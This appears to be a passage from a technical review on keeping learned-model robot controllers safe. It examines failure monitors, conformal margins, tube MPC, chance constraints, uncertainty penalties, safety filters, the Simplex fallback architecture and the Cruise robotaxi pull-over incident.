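In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on recordings of a real two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. A technician steered the robot remotely, and the usual failure was a dropped cable. The researchers trained a world model only on normal runs, so that its predicted standard deviation would rise in unfamiliar situations. The monitor smoothed this value over time and flagged a run if the highest smoothed value exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, with a target false-alarm rate of at most 15%.

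Using uncertainty as the score, the monitor caught 95.1% of failures and falsely flagged 12.1% of normal runs, averaged over 32 random splits of the data. Using the prediction residual instead, it caught 87.5% and falsely flagged 11.7%. Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty worked better because a prediction can match the outcome by chance even in an unfamiliar situation.

There were only nine failed runs, and each split used seven normal runs to set the threshold and seven to test it. The two scores differ by less than one failed run. With seven runs and a 15% target, the conformal rank formula selects the highest of the seven values, so one unusual run can shift the threshold a lot. The false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the splits.

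The detection rate doesn't measure how early the warning comes, because a run counts as caught even if uncertainty peaks after the robot drops the cable. In one example, uncertainty rose sharply before the drop, but it also rose during aborted attempts to grasp a cable, which weren't failures. Ward and colleagues caution that a harmless change, such as a new background colour, could also trigger a warning.

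False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If 10 in 1,000 runs fail, a monitor with these rates catches nine or ten of them and flags about 120 normal runs. Operators would get more than twelve false alarms for every real one, and might start to ignore the alarms. The rates may also change in use. *Foresight* (2026), which describes a monitor for long robot tasks, says the monitor's control of false alarms depends on calibration runs that match the conditions in use. It adds that a large world model may run too slowly for fast-moving tasks.

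Other monitors predict danger directly. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, used recent camera images to predict whether a system would be safe a given number of steps later. They tested their predictors on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole on a cart and a small physical car. On the racing car, the predictor with the best overall accuracy caught 82% of unsafe outcomes 60 steps ahead, 73% at 120 steps and 64% at 180. The main results count false alarms in the overall accuracy score but don't report their rate separately.

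The researchers also made the predicted probabilities more reliable. They grouped predictions with similar probabilities and used conformal prediction to set a limit on the difference between each group's average prediction and its actual share of safe outcomes. The limits held in 96.2% of tests on the racing car, 96.1% on the cart and pole and 98.5% on the physical car, against a target of 95%. For the racing car, the average limit was 9 percentage points, so a group with an average prediction of 90% would typically have between 81% and 99% safe outcomes. The guarantee applies to the group average, so an individual prediction of 90% can still be badly wrong.

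A learned monitor can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. One version predicted future images and used a second network to classify them as safe or unsafe. On normal images of the racing car, this network labelled 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe. On 500 predicted images that differed strongly from its training data, the figure was 53%. Mao and colleagues reduced it to 7% by adjusting the network during use, without new labels, until its outputs were consistent and confident across altered versions of the same image. This helped much less on the cart and pole, where the figure fell from 22% to 17%.

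## How can a planner allow for model error?

A planner can allow for model error by accepting only plans that stay safe when the predictions are somewhat wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot has to stay at least 2 m from a parked forklift. If the robot may end up as much as 0.5 m from where the model predicts, the planner should require a predicted clearance of 2.5 m. Engineers call this constraint tightening. The robot may come too close to the forklift if the extra margin is too small, but the planner may find no way past if the margin is too large.

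### Robust tube MPC

Robust tube MPC derives the margin from a worst-case limit on the model's error. The planner first computes a nominal path, which the robot would follow exactly if the model were perfect. At each step, the robot carries out the planned action plus a correction that depends on how far it has strayed from the nominal path. The tube is the region around the path that the robot can't leave as long as the model's error stays within the limit.

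Let *ε* be the largest one-step error, and let *ρ* be the fraction of a deviation that remains one step later, after the correction. The margin *m_i* for step *i* of the plan then follows the error recursion described earlier:

m_{i+1} = ρ·m_i + ε,  with m_0 = 0.

At step *i*, the planner requires a clearance from the forklift of at least 2 m plus a margin *m_i*. The table shows this margin for a one-step error of at most 0.1 m.

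| Steps ahead | No correction (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0.815 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 | 0.20 m | 0.18 m | 0.15 m |
| 5 | 0.50 m | 0.35 m | 0.19 m |
| 20 | 2.00 m | 0.53 m | just under 0.20 m |

Without correction, the planner must require 4 m of clearance after 20 steps. If feedback halves the deviation at each step, 2.2 m is enough for a plan of any length. The middle value of *ρ* comes from *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026), which uses this recursion in a controller for a two-wheeled balancing robot.

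Replanning corrects deviations anyway, but the tube lets the planner count on those corrections in advance.

Corrections need some of the actuators' strength, so the planner also has to tighten the limits on its actions. If the car behind the bus reserves 1 m/s² of its 6 m/s² of braking for corrections, it has the same 0.55 s deadline as the car with worn tyres.

### Will there still be a safe plan at the next step?

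A planner may find a safe plan at one step but none at the next. For example, a plan that covers one second might end with the car travelling at 15 m/s, 5 m from a wall. The car doesn't hit anything within that second, but it needs 18.75 m to stop. A controller is recursively feasible if having a safe plan at one step guarantees that it will have one at the next.

Tube MPC achieves this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which a known, simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The warehouse robot's plans, for example, could end with it standing still far enough from the forklift. At the next step, the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one more step of standing still.

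The reused plan must still be safe after the error that has just occurred. Suppose *ρ* is 0.5 and the robot is now 0.1 m closer to the forklift than planned. Step 2 of the old plan is now step 1. The old plan left a margin of 0.15 m there, and the new one needs only 0.10 m, so 0.05 m is spare. One correction reduces the 0.1 m deviation to exactly that amount. The same calculation works for every later step, so the reused plan meets all the constraints and is always available if the planner doesn't find a better one.

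### Estimating the error limit from data

The proof requires that no one-step error ever exceeds *ε*. An engineer might record 1,000 errors and use the largest as *ε*. Even if conditions stay the same, the next error has about a one in 1,000 chance of being larger. At ten steps a second, an error exceeds *ε* about once every 100 s on average.

If conditions change, the margin can be far too small. Suppose the floor gets wet and the one-step error rises to 0.3 m. With *ρ* at 0.5, the deviation can approach 0.6 m, but the planner has allowed for only 0.2 m, so the robot may come within 1.6 m of the forklift. If the sensors are accurate enough, a single residual above 0.1 m shows that the limit is wrong, but by then the robot may already be following a plan with too little clearance.

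Methods that learn the limit from data therefore give weaker guarantees. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) estimates the parameters of a linear system while the controller is running, and calculates how wrong those estimates could be. That calculation holds only with high probability, so recursive feasibility does too. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) estimates both the distribution of the errors and their largest possible size. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being too small, the method guarantees recursive feasibility with a probability of at least 90%. This probability refers to the data the engineers collected, so if those data were misleading, the controller will use the wrong margins at every step until somebody corrects them.

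The tube also requires a known value of *ρ*, which is a problem for neural networks. Engineers can calculate *ρ* for a linear system, but *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) explains that this is much harder for nonlinear systems and can lead to overly cautious margins. Its method for controlling a building's energy use instead measures the errors of multi-step rollouts and sets a separate margin for each step.

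### Chance constraints

A worst-case margin also covers errors that almost never happen. A chance constraint instead allows a small probability *p* of violating the limit:

P(clearance at step i ≥ 2 m) ≥ 1 − p.

If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the margin is 0.82 m for a 5% chance of violation and 1.55 m for a 0.1% chance. These chances are per step, so over 20 steps a 5% chance could add up to as much as 100%. To keep the total at or below 5% without knowing how the errors are related, the planner can allow 0.25% per step, which raises the margin to 1.40 m.

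The guarantee depends on the assumed distribution. For the bus that brakes at 6 m/s² in a third of cases, the best-fitting bell curve had a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 2.8 m/s². A planner that uses this curve and allows a 10% chance of violation will prepare for braking of up to 5.6 m/s². The bus brakes harder than that in a third of cases, so the real chance of violation is more than three times the permitted 10%.

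Gaussian-process MPC takes the standard deviation from a Gaussian process. For a single quantity, a common approximation for the variance along a rollout is

σ²_{i+1} = a²·σ²_i + σ²_GP(state, action),

where *a* is the factor by which one step multiplies a small deviation, and σ²_GP is the Gaussian process's own variance for that state and action. Because the variance depends on the action, the planner can reduce its margin by choosing familiar actions.

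Suppose the car in the earlier example measured its maximum braking once, at 15 m/s, and got 6 m/s², and that its model's mean prediction is the same at other speeds. If the planner allows a 5% chance of violation, it relies on braking of 5.0 m/s² at 16 m/s, but only 2.1 m/s² at 20 m/s. It therefore keeps a much longer gap at 20 m/s, where the prediction is less certain. If the length scale *ℓ* is too large, the margin will be too small.

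In *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026) apply a chance constraint to a learned latent state. The constraint's margin is proportional to surprise, a measure of how improbable the latest observation was under the model. They tested the controller in simulation on a system with two state variables, where the system's dynamics and sensors changed abruptly, and report that the controller adapted safely and recovered quickly.

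The proofs are less convincing. The proof of recursive feasibility uses the standard argument that the planner can reuse its old plan, which works when the old margins were large enough. But a surprising observation can raise all the margins at once, and the old plan may not satisfy the new ones. Another step of the proof requires a margin of one standard deviation of the prediction error, adjusted for how sensitive the constraint is. If the errors follow a bell curve, that margin is enough only about 84% of the time, even if the designer asked for 99%. The margin also grows only after a bad prediction.

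### Margins from conformal prediction

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used conformal margins, which don't depend on a bell curve, to plan around pedestrians. At each future step *i*, their planner requires

predicted distance to each pedestrian ≥ required distance + C_i,

where *C_i* is the conformal margin for predictions that far ahead. To keep the total miss rate over *T* steps at *α*, they allow *α/T* per step. They therefore use *α/T* instead of *α* in the rank formula given earlier.

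They first tried the method on 4,500 simulated recordings of three pedestrians, using 2,000 to train a neural network, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. They allowed a total miss rate of 5% over 20 steps (2.5 s), so each margin was the fifth-largest of the 2,000 calibration errors. In 498 of the 500 test recordings (99.6%), all the pedestrians stayed within the predicted ranges at every step. This is well above the required 95%, partly because dividing *α* by the number of steps assumes that no recording has misses at more than one step.

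In a second test, a simulated car crossed a junction with four pedestrians. Twice a second for 30 seconds, it planned the next five seconds. In one of 100 runs, it came closer to a pedestrian than allowed.

This is a good result, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Lindemann and colleagues had limited data, so they calculated the margins for 30 steps, although each run had 60. The same arithmetic gives a miss rate of up to 10% over 60 steps. They also used the smallest margin calculated for each prediction distance. Because their model of the car didn't match the simulator exactly, they let the planner break the distance limit, with a penalty, when it couldn't find a safe plan.

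The proof relies on three assumptions that matter in practice. The first is that the planner knows exactly how its own machine responds, so the margin covers only errors in predicting the pedestrians' movements. The second is that a plan satisfying the constraints exists at every step. The third is that the machine's actions don't change how the pedestrians move.

Assuming that pedestrians behave the same whatever the car does also prevents one kind of model exploitation. All candidate plans then share the same predictions and margins. No plan affects the pedestrians, so the planner can't search for one whose effect on them the model has underestimated. The planner can still exploit errors in a model of the car's own movements, because those errors can differ from plan to plan.

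### When people react to the plan

Pedestrians react to cars, so recordings of pedestrians around a slow, cautious car may not show how they behave around a faster one. The margin a planner leaves for prediction error affects its plan, the plan affects how pedestrians behave, and their behaviour determines how large the margin needs to be.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the plan gradually. They start with a margin *r* that is large enough to be safe, run the resulting plan many times and calculate a conformal margin *q* from the recordings. This margin is valid for the old plan. For the new plan, they add an allowance for the largest possible change in people's behaviour. If *q* is smaller than *r*, the new margin must satisfy

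r_new = q + κ(r − r_new),  which gives  r_new = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

Here *κ* is an upper limit on how far other people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. In a test with simulated quadcopters, *r* was 8 m, *q* was about 1.31 m and *κ* was 0.6, so the next margin was 3.82 m. After five updates, the margin was about 1.02 m.

The researchers also simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and used a predictor that ignored this reaction. The car had to keep a distance of 0.8 m during a five-second run, and the pedestrian had to stay within the predicted range in at least 90% of runs. They ran each plan 1,000 times before updating it.

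The margin settled at about 0.78 m with the allowance for reactions, and the ranges met the 90% target. Ignoring the pedestrian's reactions gave a smaller margin, about 0.54 m, but the pedestrian almost always left the predicted range. When the researchers recalculated the margin after each update without the allowance, the pedestrian also left the range almost every time at first, but the range recovered once the plan stopped changing. Leaving the range doesn't necessarily mean a collision, especially as this pedestrian moved away from the car.

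The quadcopter test provides less evidence of a safety benefit. One quadcopter flew among five others, and none of the four methods compared led to a collision in the test flights. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters having been trained to avoid collisions. The allowance did improve performance. It was the only method that reduced the margin to about 1 m, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal.

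The method relies on *κ* being large enough, but its safety formula requires *κ* to be below 1, and the proof that the margin eventually settles requires it to be below one third. The quadcopter test used 0.6, so the proof doesn't apply to that test, although the margin did settle. For real pedestrians, engineers would have to estimate *κ* from data, and an estimate based on calm adults could be too low for a child who runs after a ball. Recording 1,000 runs with real people before every update would also take a long time.

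### Penalising uncertain rollouts

An agent that trains a policy on imagined rollouts can lower the reward wherever the model is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced a widely used version for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It replaces the reward *r* with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where *u* measures the model's error for a state and action, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's true expected reward is at least its penalised reward in the model, if *u* is never smaller than the model's actual error and *λ* is large enough. A policy that does well despite the penalty must then also do well on the real machine.

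The proof can require a very large penalty. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, one version of the proof sets *λ* to 99. A model error of 0.01 then carries a penalty of 0.99, almost as large as the highest possible reward for a step. Yu and colleagues also have no way to calculate a *u* that covers every error, so in practice they use the network's predicted variance. The resulting training method is useful, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

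Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, added this kind of penalty to their model for legged robots. Five output networks share one recurrent network, and the variance of their mean predictions serves as *u*. On rollouts for the four-legged ANYmal D, the variance rose with the prediction error. That is encouraging, given Berger and colleagues' finding that disagreement can fall while the error grows. But the five output networks could still share an error from the recurrent network.

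A policy trained with *λ* at 0.2 earned high rewards in the model, but it made the real robot walk unsteadily and often collide with things. With *λ* at 1.0, the robot walked stably. With *λ* at 2.0, it stood still or made only small, ineffective movements.

The predicted reward is a poor guide for choosing *λ*, because policies trained with weak penalties exploited the model's errors. Li and colleagues compared the policies by testing them on the true dynamics. On a real machine, this would mean running policies that may fail, a risk that training on recordings was supposed to avoid.

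A revised version of the paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, also varied the training data. The table shows how well ANYmal D performed after training on a million recorded transitions.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
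| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that had collected the data scored 0.79, and one trained directly in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. Some real data helped, but a larger share made the robot fail more often. Li and colleagues explain that the real recordings contained few risky situations, so the model learned too little about what leads to a fall. A penalty that discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar situations can't teach it how to recover from them.

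The penalty also sets no firm limit, so a policy may still enter an uncertain situation if the predicted reward is high enough. Yu and colleagues prefer this to MOReL, a similar method that ends a rollout once uncertainty exceeds a threshold, because the policy can take a few uncertain steps to reach a better situation, though allowing such steps is a disadvantage when one of them could injure somebody.

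### The cost of caution

A larger margin usually makes a machine slower. A car passing a parked bus can travel at 12 m/s and still stop within 12 m if a pedestrian steps out. If the planner reserves 2 m of that distance for model error, the car must slow to about 11 m/s.

A margin can also rule out every plan. Suppose the warehouse robot has to pass between two forklifts 5 m apart and stay 2 m from each. Ignoring its own width, it needs 4 m of space. With a margin of 0.2 m on each side it needs 4.4 m and can pass, but with a margin of 2 m it needs 8 m and can't. In Lindemann and colleagues' junction test, the planner found no plan that covered the whole 30 s, because the predicted ranges for the pedestrians became too large.

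In a crowd, the same effect can make a robot stop moving, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Stopping is safe for many warehouse robots, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. Some controllers, such as the one in *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), therefore replace the limit with a very high penalty for breaking it when no safe plan exists. The planner then always returns a plan, but if that plan breaks the limit, the safety guarantee no longer applies.

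Frequent replanning reduces the performance lost to caution because predictions of the near future need smaller margins. In Lindemann and colleagues' test with three pedestrians, the average cost was 414 when the robot followed its first plan unchanged and 367 when it replanned at every step.

A better model also allows smaller margins. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) describes an elastic tube that shrinks as the controller learns more about the machine, which lets the planner find safe plans from more starting positions. The paper proves that each new tube lies inside the previous one. If the machine then changes, such as when a robot picks up a heavy load, a tube that can only shrink may be too narrow.

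To avoid freezing in a crowd, a planner can also predict how people will make way for the robot. If it assumes that they will keep walking as before, it may find every path blocked, even though most of them would step aside. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that planners that model these interactions tend to perform better in practice, but that earlier ones had no safety guarantees. If the robot relies on somebody stepping aside and that person doesn't, it may already be too close to stop.

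## What can override an unsafe action?

Engineers can add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action just before the machine carries it out and alters or replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. Without a filter, a single component chooses the action, even if the planner uses safety margins.

A safety filter receives a single action and checks only whether the machine can still be kept safe afterwards. It does not compare actions to find the best one for the task, as a planner does. The action can come from a planner, a trained policy or a person with a joystick. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that judges the action, a fallback policy that keeps the machine safe, and a rule for intervening. If the fallback policy works from the starting state, and the monitor rejects every action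 that would lead to a state where the fallback no longer works, the machine stays safe for as long as it runs.

An action can break no rule now but make a later failure unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the basic problem of safety-critical control. Checking for collisions alone is therefore not enough. For the same reason, every plan in tube MPC has to end in a state from which a simple controller can keep the machine safe.

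### Two ways to measure what is left

A control barrier function *h* assigns a number to each state, and the states where *h* is zero or more form the safe set. In discrete time, the filter accepts an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − β)·h(present state),

where β is a setting between 0 and 1. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that a smaller β makes the machine approach the edge of the safe set more slowly.

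For a car approaching a stationary bus, let *h* be the distance to the bus minus the car's braking distance. At 15 m/s the braking distance is 18.75 m, so *h* is 10 m when the car is 28.75 m from the bus. With β at 0.2, the next value of *h* must be at least 8 m. Holding speed for 0.1 s gives 8.5 m, so the filter allows it.

After *k* steps, *h* is at least (1 − β)^k times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. This proof requires an acceptable action in every safe state. The car always has one because full braking keeps *h* constant.

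Many filters of this type choose the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. If *h* is 6 m and the planner proposes holding speed, the next value of *h* would be 4.5 m, below the required 4.8 m. The filter therefore brakes at about 1.2 m/s², just enough to meet the condition.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a safety value instead. This is the smallest safety margin that the best possible manoeuvre would still leave. If ℓ(s) is the margin in state *s*, here the distance to the bus, the safety value is

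V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}.

The first term is the present margin. The second is the safety value after the best available action, as predicted by the model *f*. At 15 m/s and 25 m from the bus, the present margin is 25 m but the safety value is 6.25 m, because the car needs 18.75 m to stop. At the same speed and 15 m from the bus, the safety value is −3.75 m, so the car is bound to crash.

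In this example, *V* and *h* are the same function. In general, the Hamilton-Jacobi value gives the largest possible safe set. A barrier function can be any function that satisfies the barrier condition, and it often excludes some safe states. There is no general method for finding one.

A filter based on *V* commonly allows the proposed action unless it would bring the value to zero, in which case the filter switches to the safest action. This interferes as little as possible, but Wang, Cohen and colleagues warn that the machine may behave erratically if its main controller keeps driving it back to the boundary. The barrier filter in the example starts to slow the car when *h* is 7.5 m, so it intervenes earlier but more gently.

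Computing *V* exactly is practical only for small systems, because the standard method solves for it on a grid of states. A grid with 100 points for each of five state variables has 10 billion points. Systems with more variables usually need an approximation, such as a neural network.

### Both depend on the model

Both calculations use the model to predict the next state. Suppose the filter's model sets maximum braking at 6 m/s², but the car can manage only 4 m/s² on a wet road. At 25 m from the bus, the filter computes a safety value of 6.25 m. The car needs 28.1 m to stop, so the true value is −3.1 m. The filter doesn't apply full braking until the car is 18.75 m away, and the car hits the bus at 8.7 m/s.

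For barrier functions, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) calculates how much a limited model error weakens the guarantee. If each prediction of *h* can be wrong by at most *ε*, the filter guarantees only that *h* stays above −ε/β, provided the machine can still recover from slightly below zero. For the warehouse robot that must stay 2 m from a forklift, *h* is the distance between them minus 2 m. If *ε* is 0.1 m and β is 0.2, the robot could come within 1.5 m of the forklift. If β is 0.05, the guaranteed distance falls to zero, so the guarantee offers no protection. A small β slows the approach to the boundary, but it also requires less recovery per step once the robot has crossed it.

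A filter that uses the planner's own model adds little protection against errors in that model. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a wet road will be dry, the filter checks the planner's action against the same wrong prediction. Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failure when a predictor and an evaluator share representations and data.

### Filters inside a learned world model

Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to describe in equations. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter called LatentSafe for such failures. They trained a world model on recordings and a classifier to recognise failures in the model's latent states. They then used reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value and a fallback policy.

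In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. During a known unsafe sequence, the safety value was negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, LatentSafe reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and the robot completed the task in the other 80%.

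Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In one test, they trained a simulated car's world model on data with no right turns. The filter then judged states unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Here the missing data made the filter too cautious, but it can also make a filter too optimistic.

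*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden areas. When the world model predicted the car driving into that area, the car's position jumped to a safe place in the next prediction. Training a safety value on such rollouts would make the dangerous action score as safe.

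The safety filter UNISafe treats high epistemic uncertainty as a failure in itself. It measures this uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of networks and sets the threshold for failure by conformal prediction. Because this rule applies during training on imagined rollouts, the fallback policy also learns to avoid unfamiliar situations.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. The last row of the table shows a version that used the variance of the networks' mean predictions instead of UNISafe's usual measure of disagreement.

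| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe completed the most runs safely. Seo and colleagues also credit it with the lowest failure rate, but the variance version failed slightly less often, while leaving many more runs unfinished. They say their filter doesn't guarantee zero failures. Their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, and a model can also be wrong about familiar ones.

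*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that changes the safety filter while the machine is running. ACoFi compares the predicted safety value of each action with an updated value computed after the next image arrives. If the predictions have been too optimistic, adaptive conformal inference raises the threshold that the next action must meet.

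In a simulated driving task with obstacles, the learned safety value fell below zero in an average of 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed-threshold filter, and in 20 to 54 steps with ACoFi, depending on its settings. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with ACoFi.

The researchers counted these violations, which aren't collisions, with the same learned safety function that the filter used, so an error in that function would affect both the filter and its score. Their guarantee limits the long-run share of wrong safety estimates, but they say it doesn't certify the fallback policy as safe.

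### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, argue that ensemble disagreement and ACoFi's comparison can both stay small while the world model is wrong. They instead measure the model's error directly:

1. After each action, the encoder infers the latent state from the new images. The filter measures its distance from the latent state that the model predicted.
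2. Adaptive conformal inference converts the recorded distances into a radius.
3. For the next proposed action, the model predicts another latent state. The filter searches within the radius around it for the state with the lowest safety value.
4. If that value is at or below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

A separate set of recordings determines the largest allowed radius. This limit keeps the search from going too far into latent states with no physical meaning. The filter starts at the maximum because it hasn't yet observed any errors.

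In the first test, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. In the run they describe, the car hit an obstacle under each of LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi. The disagreement within UNISafe's ensemble was no higher inside the slippery area than outside it. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the area. The score compares two estimates from a safety function trained on the same wrong model, so they can agree even when both are wrong. The distance between predicted and observed latent states rose sharply, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

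The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 scripted trajectories, of which 1,286 ended in failure. They first tested the filters under normal conditions, where the only errors came from imperfect training. They then added errors by changing the model's time step or by delaying its images by two or four steps.

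Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. With the added errors, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate in this setting, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled the arm.

The new filter also left more tasks incomplete once the errors were added. After the fallback policy pulled the arm back, the main policy had to resume from a position it wasn't trained for. Cao and Bansal consider this less serious than an irreversible failure such as toppling a vase, because an unfinished task leaves everything intact. That is true for the arm, but a car that stops halfway through a junction is still in danger.

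A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The world model had learned from 350 successful and 150 failed demonstrations. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A filter was supposed to make the failed recordings succeed without making the successful ones fail.

In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, but LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few. In the third condition, the images arrived ten steps (about 0.7 s) late, and the best of the older filters rescued 50% fewer runs than the new one. Cao and Bansal suspect that UNISafe responded too weakly because the delayed images were still similar to those its ensemble was trained on.

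This is the best evidence so far that a latent filter can respond to a wrong model on real hardware. But the replays repeated recorded actions whatever happened, so they don't show how a policy would react to being overridden, or whether UNISafe would stall the robot, as it did in simulation.

The new filter took an average of 39.59 ms per step on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others. This was fast enough for the arm, which runs at 15 steps a second and so has 67 ms per step. A controller running at 100 steps a second would have only 10 ms.

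Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees". Their theorem limits how often the model's error exceeds the radius. With the settings they used on the real arm, the error may exceed it in up to 45% of steps, plus another 11% in a ten-second run, and this limit holds with a probability of only 75%. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings. If the recordings contain no recoveries by the fallback policy, the filter's interventions can violate this assumption.

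The method also depends on what the encoder includes in the latent state. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the latent state left out a block in the ball's path. If the predicted and observed latent states both omit it, the distance between them can be small while the ball rolls towards the block.

### Simplex and the last safe moment to switch

All of these latent filters use a learned fallback policy. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, instead falls back on a simple controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine back to a safe state, and a switch hands over control before that becomes impossible.

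When a monitor can switch control from a complex controller to a simple one, engineers have to prove that the simple controller, the monitor and the switch work, and that a fault in the complex controller can't disable them. They don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe. For example, a neural network chosen for its performance could drive a car, with a fixed braking routine as the fallback.

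The monitor has to allow for every delay in the handover. Suppose it checks the car every 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.3 s to respond. At 15 m/s, the car can travel 6 m before it starts to slow, so the switch must act at least 24.75 m from a stationary bus. If it acts at 18.75 m, the braking distance without any delay, the car could hit the bus at about 8.5 m/s.

Some newer filters calculate this point while the machine is running. They simulate the proposed action followed by the fallback controller, and accept the action only if the fallback brings the machine to a known safe state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares Backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, three methods that rely on a fallback controller. Engineers don't have to compute a safety value for every possible state in advance, but the simulation still needs an accurate model of how the machine responds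 to the fallback.

The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If that controller resumes as soon as the car is barely safe, it may immediately cause another takeover. Requiring a larger safety margin for the return than for the takeover prevents rapid switching.

### A fallback can act on the wrong state

A simple fallback still depends on the system correctly identifying its situation. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her before stopping.

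According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the robotaxi then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. It moved about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph (3 m/s) before stopping again. In its recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise said its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and therefore ordered the car to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

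Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. In this case the car was able to pull over, but its software had wrongly estimated the pedestrian's position. The danger came from an action meant to make the situation safer, unlike in the Cruise collision with a bus that March.

The software needed to detect that somebody might be under the car, or to stay still when it couldn't rule this out, so a more reliable pull-over controller wouldn't have helped. A separate sensor can help detect a person there, but a monitor that receives the same wrong classification will allow the same manoeuvre.

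### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a useful fallback only if the machine is safe once it has stopped. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, where the next driver first sees it from 100 m away. If she is travelling at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s², she hits it at about 15 m/s. The car should therefore try to reach the hard shoulder, but this takes longer than stopping in its lane and requires reliable steering and a correct estimate of the surrounding traffic.

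An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre it can fly. The F-16 fighter's Auto GCAS system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when it predicts an imminent crash into the ground. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s and can reduce that speed by 40 m/s every second. It needs 125 m of height to stop descending, and each second of delay adds 100 m. The monitor also needs the height of the terrain, and if its map is wrong, it may trigger the pull-up too late.

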